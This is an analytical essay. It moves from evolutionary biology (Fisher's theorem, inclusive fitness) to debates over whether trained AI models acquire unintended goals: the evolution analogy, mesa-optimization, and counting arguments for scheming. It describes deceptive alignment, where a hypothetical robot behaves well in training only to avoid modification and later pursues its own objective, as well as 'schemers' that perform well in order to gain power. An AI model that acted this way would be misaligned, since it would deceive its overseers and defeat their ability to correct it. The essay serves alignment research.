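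George Price later showed that Fisher's fundamental theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from genes becoming more or less common, with each gene's effect on fitness held fixed. Fisher classed the rest as "deterioration of the environment", which includes changes in the social environment.

The prisoner's dilemma shows both parts. In a population with 90 percent cooperators, cooperators average 2.7 offspring and defectors average 4.6, for an overall average of 2.89. In the next generation the share of cooperators is 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or about 84 percent. If the two payoffs had stayed at 2.7 and 4.6, the larger share of defectors would have raised the average by 0.112. This equals the variance in fitness, 0.325, divided by the average, 2.89, which is the form the theorem takes when generations don't overlap. But with fewer cooperators to exploit, both types get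 less, which lowers the average by 0.187. The average therefore falls by 0.075.

*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) restates the theorem this way, as the first of two terms that together give the exact total change. In sexually reproducing organisms, the variance in the theorem is the *additive* part, which comes from summing the average effects of single genes. In the sickle-cell example, this part falls to zero at the resting point, where A and S copies do equally well, even though people's genes still cause differences in fitness.

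Price was disappointed that the theorem didn't say more, and some mathematical geneticists still doubt that the partial change means anything biologically. In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Grafen (2020) replies that Darwin described selection as an improving process, and that stating this exactly requires separating the effect of selection from everything else. The separation is useful, but it gives no reason to expect mean fitness to rise overall, just as a swimmer's speed through the water doesn't show whether she is making progress against a current.

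Grafen's own model also shows that the theorem covers only part of how selection raises fitness when the best value of a trait keeps shifting. The theorem includes the gain from moving the population's average towards that value, but leaves out the gain from removing extreme individuals, which keeps trait values close together.

### Individuals as maximizers

Gardner takes Fisher's theorem to show that selection makes individuals look as though they were designed to maximize their own fitness, and that it doesn't work for the good of the species. This view correctly predicts that defectors will spread, though he adds that the prediction can fail when relatives interact.

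Suppose each animal plays half its games with a close relative of its own type and half with a partner picked at random. If a fraction p of the animals cooperate, cooperators average 1.5 + 1.5p offspring per game and defectors 1 + 2p, so cooperators are ahead unless everyone already cooperates. Cooperation spreads, and the population's average rises to 3. Yet any cooperator would get more offspring by defecting in a given game, for example 5 instead of 3 against another cooperator. Cooperators do well because their partners are more likely to cooperate.

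William Hamilton dealt with this in 1964 by defining *inclusive fitness*. We start with an individual's own offspring, subtract the effects of what others did for or to it, and add the effects of its actions on others, weighted by how closely related they are. A trait spreads if

rB > C

where C is the cost to the individual, B the benefit to a relative and r their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. A bird that gives up one chick so that its sister can raise three more gains 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 in inclusive fitness, so genes for such help can spread. Gardner argues that, with this measure, individuals again look like maximizers even among relatives, because an individual's inclusive fitness depends only on its own actions.

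In a series of papers known as the formal Darwinism project, Grafen has tried to make the connection between genes and maximizing individuals exact. He writes equations for how gene frequencies change, and an optimization program in which an individual "chooses" from a set of possible traits to maximize a quantity. He then proves links between the two. Roughly, every individual has the best trait in the set if and only if selection is not changing any gene's frequency and no alternative in the set could spread.

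These links describe a population at an optimum, but they don't show that real populations reach one. In the sickle-cell population, gene frequencies have stopped changing but most people don't have the fittest type. A new version of the gene that gave all its carriers the fitness of AS could spread if it arose, but selection can't make it arise. According to Novick, Jonathan Birch also objected that what Grafen formalizes is not apparent design. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) gives reasons to doubt that selection has a robust tendency to produce optimal traits, since steady improvement depends on the stability of the environment, the strength of drift and the genetics of the trait. Some researchers assume that the genetics will be simple, a bet they call the "phenotypic gambit".

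Defenders of maximization have also narrowed what they mean by it. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* (2021) supports the view that a strategy is maximal if no rare mutant can do better against a population that already uses it. In the original game, a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 while the defectors get about 1. Defection is therefore maximal in this sense, even though the defectors would all have three times as many offspring if they all cooperated.

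### Treating nature or an organism as an agent

In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists write about agency. Sometimes they write as if an organism had goals and used its traits as strategies to reach them. At other times they write as if natural selection were the agent, a "Mother Nature" who compares designs and picks the best. Okasha thinks the first can be scientifically useful, but he is more critical of the second.

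The examples above give reasons to doubt that natural selection optimizes anything. If it maximized average fitness, it would not replace cooperators with defectors. If it maximized each person's fitness, it would not produce a population in which four people in five lack the fittest combination of genes. We could say that it maximizes the spread of whichever gene does better at the moment, but this only restates what happens.

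Okasha also says that treating an organism as an agent requires unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to the same overall goal. A bird's wings, beak and nesting habits all help it leave offspring, so it makes sense to ask what the bird is trying to achieve by laying four eggs. Unity of purpose can break down when genes within one organism compete. Some house mice carry a stretch of chromosome, the t haplotype, that damages sperm lacking it and so gets into far more than half of a male's offspring, although males with two copies are sterile. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (2022) recommends asking what a single selfish gene is "trying" to do, while using population genetics to check the reasoning. The t haplotype is "trying" to get into the next generation, even at the expense of the mouse's fertility, so a biologist who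 calls the mouse a maximizer has to explain why the haplotype's effects don't count.

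## The argument from human evolution to trained models

A biologist can treat a person, like a bird, as a strategy for leaving offspring, but few people try to have as many children as they can. Many alignment researchers see a warning about AI in this. Natural selection shaped people by their reproductive success, yet people want other things, so training a model on some objective may also produce a model that wants something else. The argument runs:

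1. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans pursue other things, as their use of contraception shows.
3. Training a model resembles evolution in the relevant respects.
4. So trained models will pursue things other than their training objective.

### From squirrels to lecture notes

Yudkowsky gave an early account of the first two premises in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he points out that no brain had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) compared evolution to the training process and the human brain to the trained model. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

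The online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses squirrels to explain why evolution produced simple urges rather than a desire to pass on genes. In principle, a squirrel could store nuts because it wanted to pass on its genes and knew that winter was coming. But squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them could plan like that. A slight urge to hide nuts was much easier for mutation to produce, and animals with the urge survived more often. Similarly, it was easier for genes to link pleasure to the taste of sugar than to the concept of nutrition.

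Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the score soonest. If raters reward flattery, a model may acquire an urge to flatter people without any wish to help them. Two goals may also fit the training data equally well, such as helping users and getting users to say that the model helped. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a much smarter AI built this way would steer towards something that people would find weird and pointless, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

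The human case now appears in undergraduate lecture notes. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) calls humans a "famous example" of a system whose objectives differ from the objective that shaped it. In Hanada's account, people act for pleasure, love and curiosity, which once led them to leave more offspring, but now they use contraception, and their taste for sweet food makes them overweight. Hanada does not mention the objections other writers have raised to each premise.

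### Was fitness the target?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala objects to the first premise. Suppose a breeder who likes light-coloured moths has 100 moths. Thirty-six carry two light copies of a colour gene, 48 carry one light and one dark copy, and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder keeps every moth that looks light enough, which means all of the 36, three quarters of the 48 and half of the 16. If each moth kept passes on 100 copies of the gene, each light copy in the original population leaves 45 copies on average, and each dark copy leaves 32.5.

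Those two numbers are the fitnesses of the light and dark genes. But the breeder was selecting for light moths, and the numbers only measure how strong that selection was. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds select moths by eating the ones they can see. In English cities blackened by soot, birds ate more of the light moths, and when the air cleared they ate more of the dark ones. On this view, what evolution selects for keeps changing, whereas developers can keep their criterion constant. Sotala therefore expects an AI to be *more* likely than a human to keep doing what it was selected to do.

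A reply in the discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* describes animals that move from a cold place to a warm one. We can say that selection first favoured long fur and then short fur, or that it favoured "long fur in the cold, short fur in the heat" all along. In the second description, fitness would be a very long list of such rules. Another reader pointed out that training has shifting targets too, since when a program learns Go by playing copies of itself, a winning tactic may stop working once its opponents improve. Sotala answered that the program still gets its reward for winning, whereas bacteria may face selection for producing a toxin and later for not producing it.

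Sotala's correction is fair, and it fits the doubts about whether selection maximizes anything. But it doesn't show that creatures selected for something will pursue it, because the moths became lighter without trying to. Sotala's better examples are motives. Selection favoured people who cared about their children, and most parents do care. However, we can name that motive as the target only because we already know people have it. A developer has to predict which of several motives a model will end up with when all of them produce the same good answers in training.

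"Fitness" also has more than one reading. Suppose people someday replace their DNA with another material that carries the same information. A comment on *Have we really forsaken natural selection* notes that they would fail if selection had been for DNA, but succeed if it had been for heritable information in any form. The history of selection fits both readings. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything. This does not reassure him, because an AI might likewise decide that its makers' wishes were too incoherent to count, or not care about them.

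### Are humans a failure by evolution's standard?

Soares supports the second premise with a thought experiment in which someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A being that cared only about its inclusive fitness would accept, but almost everyone would be horrified. This is good evidence that people don't literally maximize fitness, though it doesn't show how far their behaviour has departed from what selection favoured.

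Contraception is weaker evidence of a recent break between human behavior and reproductive success than it seems. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* dates the break to a late burst of technology. Sotala replies that people have always limited their families, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have had smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. People may therefore still be weighing children against other things much as their ancestors did. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* makes a similar point about the sweetener sucralose, one of the book's examples. Too much sugar harms health and fertility, so a substitute improves people's reproductive success.

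Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) and calls humans a triumph of alignment. Humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually turned animals against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations whose members stopped having children as they became more intelligent.

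Critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, even if their total number falls. One imagined a gene that slightly raises its carriers' reproduction, while each copy slightly lowers everyone's. It would spread even if it drove the species to extinction, much as defectors replace cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans aren't a failure by any reasonable one.

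Cannell measures the success of the species by the number of people alive, whereas the second premise is about what individuals pursue. Suppose a couple could raise six children but have two because they want to travel. A world population of eight billion doesn't make that choice any better for their genes. Cannell's measure still matters for AI, because developers may not care what goals a model has if its results are good. But good results can end when circumstances change, and birth rates in many countries are now too low to maintain their populations. Cannell expects genes for wanting children to spread if other motives no longer lead people to have enough children. That correction takes generations, and it works only if enough people remain to reproduce.

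### What evolution edits and what training edits

The third premise has attracted the most detailed criticism. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, distinguishes natural selection from learning within a lifetime. Selection changes the genome slightly once a generation, or about every 20 years. In that time, a brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates, guided by its own reward signals and prediction errors. Each person starts learning afresh, and what they learn outlasts them only if culture passes it on. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that performs the task.

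In the usual analogy, evolution trained humans on the savannah and then "deployed" them in a world of ice cream and condoms. Pope argues that ancient and modern people are separate training runs of a similar learning system on different data. A child who grows up near an ice-cream shop learns to want ice cream by eating it. The child is unlike a finished model that behaved well in training but behaves badly in a new setting.

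Steven Byrnes offers a different parallel in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, training corresponds to learning during a lifetime, and the trained model corresponds to an adult. Byrnes thinks automated search is best for finding programs that are quick to run but too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms are slow to run and rest on a few simple principles, so people can write them. He expects it to be very hard to give an AI the right goals either way.

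A defender of the argument can point out, as Buckman notes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, that under a few assumptions the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. Evolution is then a slow, noisy form of gradient descent. This supports the claim that the two processes make changes in similar ways, but Pope's and Byrnes's objections are about what the processes change.

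Yudkowsky and Soares accept that difference in another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, and argue that it makes matters worse. Everything that natural selection built into people had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. That is too little for a complete guide to lying, so genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends. A network has room for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can seem friendly without being a real friend.

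This is a reasonable hypothesis about gradient descent, but human evolution can't be the evidence for it, because by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, humans did develop friendship. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same bottleneck. There may be no genome that makes every adult want some abstract goal regardless of upbringing, so evolution's failure to find one is little evidence of whether developers can train such a goal into a working network.

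In the discussion of Byrnes's 2025 review of the debate, *Sharp left turn discourse*, one reader said that developers can give a model detailed written specifications, while evolution gave people only crude desires for things like food and comfort. Byrnes replied that the real test would come later, when AI systems could keep learning and revising their ideas without human help. Motives that held up in earlier models might not last through that process.

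A 2025 draft, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, finds another difference. A neuron can fire repeatedly, which makes it easy for genes to build a brain that improves its own behaviour in a loop. A typical language model uses each weight only once to compute the next piece of text, so a loop inside that computation is much harder to build. The difference matters less for models that write out long chains of reasoning, because they run the whole network again for every piece of text.

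### What one case can show

Pope concludes that forecasts about AI should not draw on evolution. He imagines a carmaker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can ignore its record, he argues, because they know the cause and can avoid it. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from similar cases. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* adds that Pope's account of evolutionary history is partly misleading, which weakens the claim that we know the cause.

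Whether Pope is right depends on which conclusion the argument is meant to support. A weak conclusion is that the training objective doesn't determine what a model pursues. Supporting it only requires refuting the claim that selecting for a result always produces something that pursues that result, and one counterexample is enough. Humans are a counterexample if selection favoured traits for their effects on reproduction and people don't put reproduction first. The third premise then only has to be that training also selects on results. This version of the argument doesn't require fitness to be a constant target, a genome to resemble a network, or humans to be a reproductive failure.

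Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts a similar conclusion. One reader replied that the underlying argument never needed evolution, because a low loss doesn't show how a network achieves it, so we can't safely infer what the network will do in unfamiliar situations. The maze program that learned to follow green arrows illustrates the same problem.

The strong conclusion is that a trained model *will* pursue something alien to us, with disastrous results. For this conclusion to hold, the model must pursue goals consistently enough for them to matter. Those goals must be far from the intended ones, or become so as the model gains knowledge and power, and developers must fail to correct them in time. Human evolution must also be a good guide to how training goes wrong. The third premise therefore has to hold in detail, and Pope's and Byrnes's objections count directly against it.

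Soares regards it as uncontroversial that people don't maximize fitness, but sees more room for argument over whether an AI that valued goodness only as much as we value fitness would create a bad future. He thinks it would, because two slightly different goals can have very different best outcomes when pursued to the extreme.

Human history gives this mixed support. One of Sotala's critics observed that old motives such as curiosity and the fear of death led people to eradicate smallpox, which their ancestors could not have done. A smarter AI could similarly find drastic new ways to satisfy motives that had seemed harmless. Sotala answered that ancient people, who also lost relatives to disease, would have understood the aim and perhaps cheered.

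In the exchanges after the book, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* also proposes a rival analogy, in which training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Breeders choose the trait they want and can change their choices when they see a bad result. This makes a disaster seem less inevitable, but the weak conclusion still holds, because someone who breeds from the calmest puppies may get dogs that like people or dogs that are merely sluggish.

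*The Evolution Argument Sucks* proposes dropping analogies altogether. Casualties in the war in Ukraine, for example, should be estimated from evidence about that war, not from the fact that most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people. Evolution may have been a fair starting point for thinking about AI in 2005, but researchers can now train models and observe how they behave in new situations. Byrnes could answer that these experiments don't yet include an AI that revises its own ideas for years. Human history is a closer example of that, but human brains acquired their motives in a different way from trained models.

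## The concept of a mesa-optimizer and the argument built on it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* compares training to evolution, but only as an illustration, and warns that the comparison would not survive intense scrutiny. Its main argument is that training might turn a neural network into an optimizer with its own objective, which might differ from the one the developers chose.

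### Base and mesa, outer and inner

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" to replace "optimization daemon", which alignment researchers had used earlier. They wanted a new name because the old one came from discussions about humans and evolution and made software sound like a person. They chose *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*. A *base optimizer*, such as gradient descent, searches for a network that does well on a *base objective*, such as reward. If that network runs its own search, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to rank options is its *mesa-objective*. The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it.

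*Outer alignment* is the problem of getting the base objective to match what the developers want. The developers of the health-cost algorithm failed at this when they trained it to predict cost instead of need. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Suppose a program earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. In a later maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that still goes to a door is *robustly aligned*, and one that goes to the furniture is *pseudo-aligned*.

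Hubinger and colleagues illustrate pseudo-alignment with cleaning robots. One robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors, so it scatters the dust again when it finishes. Another's is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans well until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant instead. A third robot's objective is for as little stuff as possible to exist. It cleans only because it wrongly believes that this destroys the dirt, so it would become a worse cleaner if it learned that the dirt still exists.

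In *deceptive alignment*, a mesa-optimizer does what training rewards only so that it won't be modified. Imagine a robot whose developers want it to go to corner A of a grid, while its own objective is to reach corner B. It will run five times, and the developers can modify it only after the first run and after the second. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change its objective to A, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the other three. A robot that understood all this would behave perfectly in training. To do this, it would need an objective that covers later runs, some idea of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

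### From search to the wrong goal

The argument for expecting such systems can be set out in five steps:

1. Search is compact and copes well with new situations, so training on varied tasks tends to favour networks that search.
2. A search needs an objective by which to rank its options.
3. Many objectives fit the training data equally well.
4. So the network may learn an objective that differs from the intended one.
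5. Because the network searches, it may pursue that objective competently in new situations where the two objectives conflict.

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons for the first step, one of which is compactness. A list of every turn through a long maze takes up more space than a short program that can find a way through any maze. If training favours short descriptions, it may produce the program even when there is only one maze to solve.

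Their other reason is that a search can adapt to each situation as it arises. They express this in a small model. Training supplies P bits of optimization power, which it has to spread over N situations. It can spend some of this, f(x), on building a search that then supplies x bits in every situation. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a search that supplies 20 bits in each situation uses 600 of them. With 10 situations, a network without the search gets 100 bits for each, and a network with it gets 40 + 20 = 60. With 100 situations, the network without the search gets 10 bits for each, and the network with it gets 4 + 20 = 24. The search is worth building when there are more than 30 situations.

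The model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. If what a network learns in one situation helps in the next, rules of thumb will do better than the formula predicts. Search also takes time whenever the network runs, so any pressure for speed works against search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that their assumptions were questionable and called their work "still only speculative".

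They support the third step with the example of a lamp that lights ten seconds after someone presses a button. A program rewarded when the lamp lights may come to value either the light or pressing the button. The data could be used to distinguish these two values, since the reward arrives with the light. But training selects programs by their behavior, and both programs press the button as often as they can.

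The argument assumes that a network's goal can be separated from the skills used to pursue it, that the goal has definite content and persists across contexts, and that optimizers can be clearly distinguished from other models. Critics have challenged each of these assumptions.

### A goal apart from the skills

In the maze story, we imagine replacing "red things" with "doors" without changing the program's ability to find its way. Engineers can do the same with an ordinary chess program by reversing the sign of its score, so that the same search looks for losing moves. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that a trained network is unlikely to have a "goal slot" whose contents can be swapped like this. To be ready for any goal, the network would have to keep information and skills that its actual task never uses, when it could specialize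 instead.

They add that even an explicit scoring rule may be a poor guide to what a system does. Imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the model proposes only a few plans, the result will mostly reflect what language models tend to propose. If it proposes an enormous number, the chosen plan will probably exploit the classifier's errors, for example by having staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. A plan to blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery probably won't be chosen, because the classifier learned from ordinary hospital plans, and nothing in them would make blackmail score especially well.

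This planner is an optimizer by the search definition, yet it doesn't pursue fewer lawsuits by every available means. The example is a good reason to doubt that search plus a score makes a system pursue a goal coherently. It is less reassuring about a system whose scoring rule depends on a broad understanding of consequences.

*Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* distinguishes running a search as part of a task from trying to change the world. A language model might search its input for the word that best answers a question. Training could produce this kind of search because it is compact, but compactness gives the model no reason to acquire a goal about anything outside the text. One reader replied that a model able to solve really hard problems would in practice be a powerful optimizer in many other areas. The author expected a question-answering model to answer either well or badly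 on unfamiliar inputs, but was more worried about models rewarded over a whole conversation, because what they write affects what they read next.

### What is the frog snapping at?

On the training mazes, the program's behaviour fits "seek doors" and "seek red things" equally well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the same difficulty about frogs. In a pond where most small black dots are flies, a frog that snaps at black dots will eat just as well as one that snaps at flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of the two a frog aims at. Since natural selection could not determine which, he concluded that the theory of natural selection had a serious problem.

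Belrose and Pope conclude instead that the frog has no precise goal, only a pattern of behaviour that people can describe either way. On this view, which they call *goal reductionism*, one predicts a model's goals by looking at the behaviour illustrated in its training data.

The red doors can still cause harm. We can put a black pellet in front of the frog and see whether it snaps, and we can paint the doors blue and see what the program does. There will be a fact about what it does, even if there was none about what it had been seeking before. But without a definite goal behind the behaviour, we can predict less about the next test from the last one. The program might go to the red furniture in one maze and to the blue door in another.

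### Does the goal last?

Neural networks often behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, and a learned search may be just as fragile. *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* therefore predicts that many models will act as optimizers on some inputs and not on others. A model whose search breaks down in a new setting is usually less dangerous than one that competently does the wrong thing. The essay acknowledges that this will become less reassuring as models generalize better.

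Deceptive alignment also requires the model's goal to survive further training. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that the goal might "crystallize". Once the model does everything that training rewards, its real objective no longer affects its behaviour, so training does little to change it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, doubts that a model could reliably protect its goal by playing along with training. If its goals are a tangle of habits, impulses and skills, then training that improves the skills may alter the goals as well. And if a goal has no effect on behaviour, it may drift, because training doesn't correct changes to it.

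### The grandmaster with one second to move

A chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move can't work through the possible continuations, so they play what looks right, using judgement shaped by years of working through continuations. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (2023) suggests that trained networks are probably similar, with a messy stack of rules of thumb that approximate the results of a search and sometimes include pieces of one. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many times it can repeat a step while computing the next piece of text. To run a textbook search, it would have to store copies of the same procedure in several layers, which seems wasteful. A reader answered that a network may have room for such copies if they help with many tasks.

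If the essay is right, mesa-optimization comes in degrees, and researchers who look for a separate optimizer module won't find one. The essay also makes testable predictions, such as that a language model will use different internal circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, although one search method could handle both.

The blurred line is little reason to worry less about what such systems can do, since a grandmaster with one second to move still beats nearly everyone. It mainly makes the term "mesa-optimizer" less useful. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* proposes the term *malign generalization* instead, for cases where a deployed system does something so bad that its developers would have preferred it to fail completely.

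In the discussion below that essay, one reader distinguished three worries. A model might generalize badly in any way. It might behave as though it had a goal other than the base objective. Or it might contain an explicit search, a model of the world and a stored utility function. The reader thought the 2019 paper had led most people to worry about the explicit search when they should worry about the wrong goal, however the network implements it. The co-author who had been willing to drop the claim about optimizers agreed and admitted to using "mesa-optimizer" in this looser sense, but still thought "malign generalization" was inadequate because a solution would probably need some theory of how goal-directed systems work.

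### Counting goals

The five steps establish only that a network *may* learn the wrong objective. People often use a counting argument to claim that it probably will. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, wrote that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned, because there are many more ways to be pseudo-aligned than robustly aligned.

Carlsmith uses a similar idea to discuss *schemers*, his term for models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. He avoids "deceptive alignment" because people use it for several kinds of deception. If performing well helps a model gain power, a very wide range of goals would give it a reason to perform well. Goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people and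 understands how developers are training it.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. Networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else vastly outnumber networks that generalize, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce failures. In one experiment, researchers taught a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions get all the examples right, and almost all of them are useless on the remaining problems, yet the network learned to add. Other researchers rewarded networks for failing on new examples, and found that networks that fit their training data but fail on new examples do exist and lie close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

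We therefore can't infer what training will produce from the number of possibilities without knowing how training chooses among them. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) adds that the count itself may be ill-defined, because a "random goal" is no better defined than a random line. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a random line across the circle, the probability that the part of the line inside the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we pick the line. It is 1/3 if we pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the midpoint at random.

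Defenders reply that we should count settings of the network's parameters, not functions. Suppose a network has ten switches. A simple rule needs three of them in certain positions and works whatever the other seven are, so 2⁷ = 128 settings implement it. A complicated rule needs all ten in certain positions, so only one setting implements it. Even if there are 100 complicated rules, a random setting is more likely to implement the simple rule than a complicated one. If we count this way, the argument leads to the correct prediction that networks generalize.

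In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one contributor argued that this way of counting still favours unwanted goals, because the simplest goals are unlikely to be the ones people want and a scheming model can give the right answers in training whatever its goal is. But this assumes that the model can already scheme. Another contributor pointed out that the conclusion now depends entirely on the measure of simplicity. In a video game experiment, a program had learned to run to the right because the coin was always there, and moving the coin in about 2 percent of the training levels was enough to make it go for the coin. The program learned none of the countless stranger goals that also fitted those levels.

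Carlsmith also gives arguments that don't treat training as a random draw. A model might acquire a long-term goal early on because the goal leads to good results, then begin to protect it once the model understands its own training. Or, once a model has that understanding, turning it into a schemer might be the easiest way for gradient descent to raise its score. Both arguments require a path of small changes that each improve performance. Carlsmith also sees pressure against scheming, because a schemer has to spend effort on plotting that an honest model can spend on the task.

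Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their parody is a good reason not to base a high estimate on counting alone. But it doesn't justify an estimate as low as theirs, because we can't infer from networks' success at addition which goal a model will learn when two equally simple goals fit the data.

### Later systems, and a hypothesis that hardened

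Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so a defender of the argument can accept that older networks were collections of rules of thumb. The limited number of layers matters less when a model writes out its reasoning and reads it back, as *Clarifying mesa-optimization* recognizes. Developers now run language models as agents that plan, use tools and keep memories, as Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Institutional AI*. People want systems that can carry out long tasks, so they may build goal-directed optimizers on purpose.

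These are good reasons to expect more search, but weaker reasons to expect a lasting mesa-objective. An agent that writes down three travel plans and picks the cheapest has compared options by a criterion, but it may have taken that criterion from the user's request and may use a different one for the next user.

*Institutional AI* also shows how the hypothesis can be repeated with more confidence than it was first given. In its summary, Pierucci and colleagues write that capable models "can" acquire diverging goals. A few lines later they describe a "core mechanism" by which training favors compact algorithms that search, and three pressures that "render mesa-optimization likely in capable systems". They cite only the 2019 paper for these pressures, and that paper offered them as hypotheses. They also cite research on networks that learn from examples in their input, but a network can do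 that without having a goal that conflicts with its training. Their proposal to govern AI agents with rules, monitoring and sanctions while they run doesn't depend on this mechanism, because tests in which models behaved harmfully would be reason enough to consider it.

In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) thinks the vocabulary encourages such slips, and lists "mesa objective" among the terms to distrust. Turner borrows a test from an old memo about AI. A programmer who has named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes it understands.

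We can test the mesa-optimizer argument by replacing the word "objective" with a neutral label. Suppose a network contains a component, G0034, whose output was high whenever the network did well in training. The network might find inventive ways to raise G0034's output in new situations, but this description gives no reason to think it will. Calling the component an "objective" makes that conclusion seem to follow.

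Several readers thought Turner was blaming words for mistakes in reasoning. They said that when someone argues badly with a loaded term, critics can unpack the term and point to the faulty step. One added that the presence of misleading words doesn't show that the case for AI risk depends on them. This is fair, and the argument can survive that test if researchers find evidence about what G0034 does. But Turner estimated that these word games had wasted about 3,000 hours of his time, so the faulty steps may be hard to notice for someone who accepts the argument.

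### What the term leads people to look for

Someone who expects mesa-optimizers will want to find the search process inside a network and read off its objective. Hubinger and colleagues hoped for tools that could do this. If the goal is spread across thousands of rules of thumb, there may be no objective to read. Researchers might then waste their effort or, worse, conclude that a model is safe because they found no objective.

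The term also affects which risks seem most urgent. Carlsmith's report, written at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, recommends studying whether models understand their own situation, testing them with fake opportunities to escape, and improving interpretability and security. A funder who accepts his 25 percent estimate has a strong reason to pay for this work, while one who accepts Belrose and Pope's 0.1 percent may prefer to fund work on ordinary errors and misuse.

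People who agree that inner alignment is a serious problem may be worried about different failures that need different remedies. Painting some of the training doors blue could fix a program that had learned to seek red, but it would not fix the robot on the grid, which would go to corner A whenever it believed that its developers could still modify it.

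## Whether trained networks search internally

To test whether a network is an optimizer by the 2019 search definition, researchers can look for four parts: several candidates, an evaluation of them, a choice that depends on the evaluation, and an explicitly represented objective. One tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some quantity, such as a future chess move, from the network's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing an input). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Better evidence of use comes from an *intervention*, in which researchers change some activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

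### Gradient descent inside one layer

Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do this by running gradient descent on the examples.

A transformer's *attention* layers let each position in the input gather information from the others. Each layer gives every position a key, a value and a query. It multiplies one position's query by every key to get scores. Ordinary attention turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, then adds up the values using those weights. *Linear* attention skips the conversion and weights the values by the scores themselves.

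Take the earlier data for fitting a line, (1, 1) and (2, 3), and suppose we want a prediction at x = 3. Gradient descent started with a slope of 0 and moved to 0.7 in its first step, so it predicts 2.1. Now let a linear attention layer use each x as a key, each y as a value and the new x as the query. The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and the weighted sum of the values is 3 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 21. If the layer's parameters multiply this by 0.1, the result is also 2.1. The two calculations agree because

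η(Σ xᵢyᵢ)x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

The left side is the prediction after one gradient step from zero with step size η, and the right side is linear attention. The layer also subtracts its predictions from the known values, which leaves 0.3 and 1.6. A second layer can fit these remainders and add 1.05 to the prediction, as a second gradient step would.

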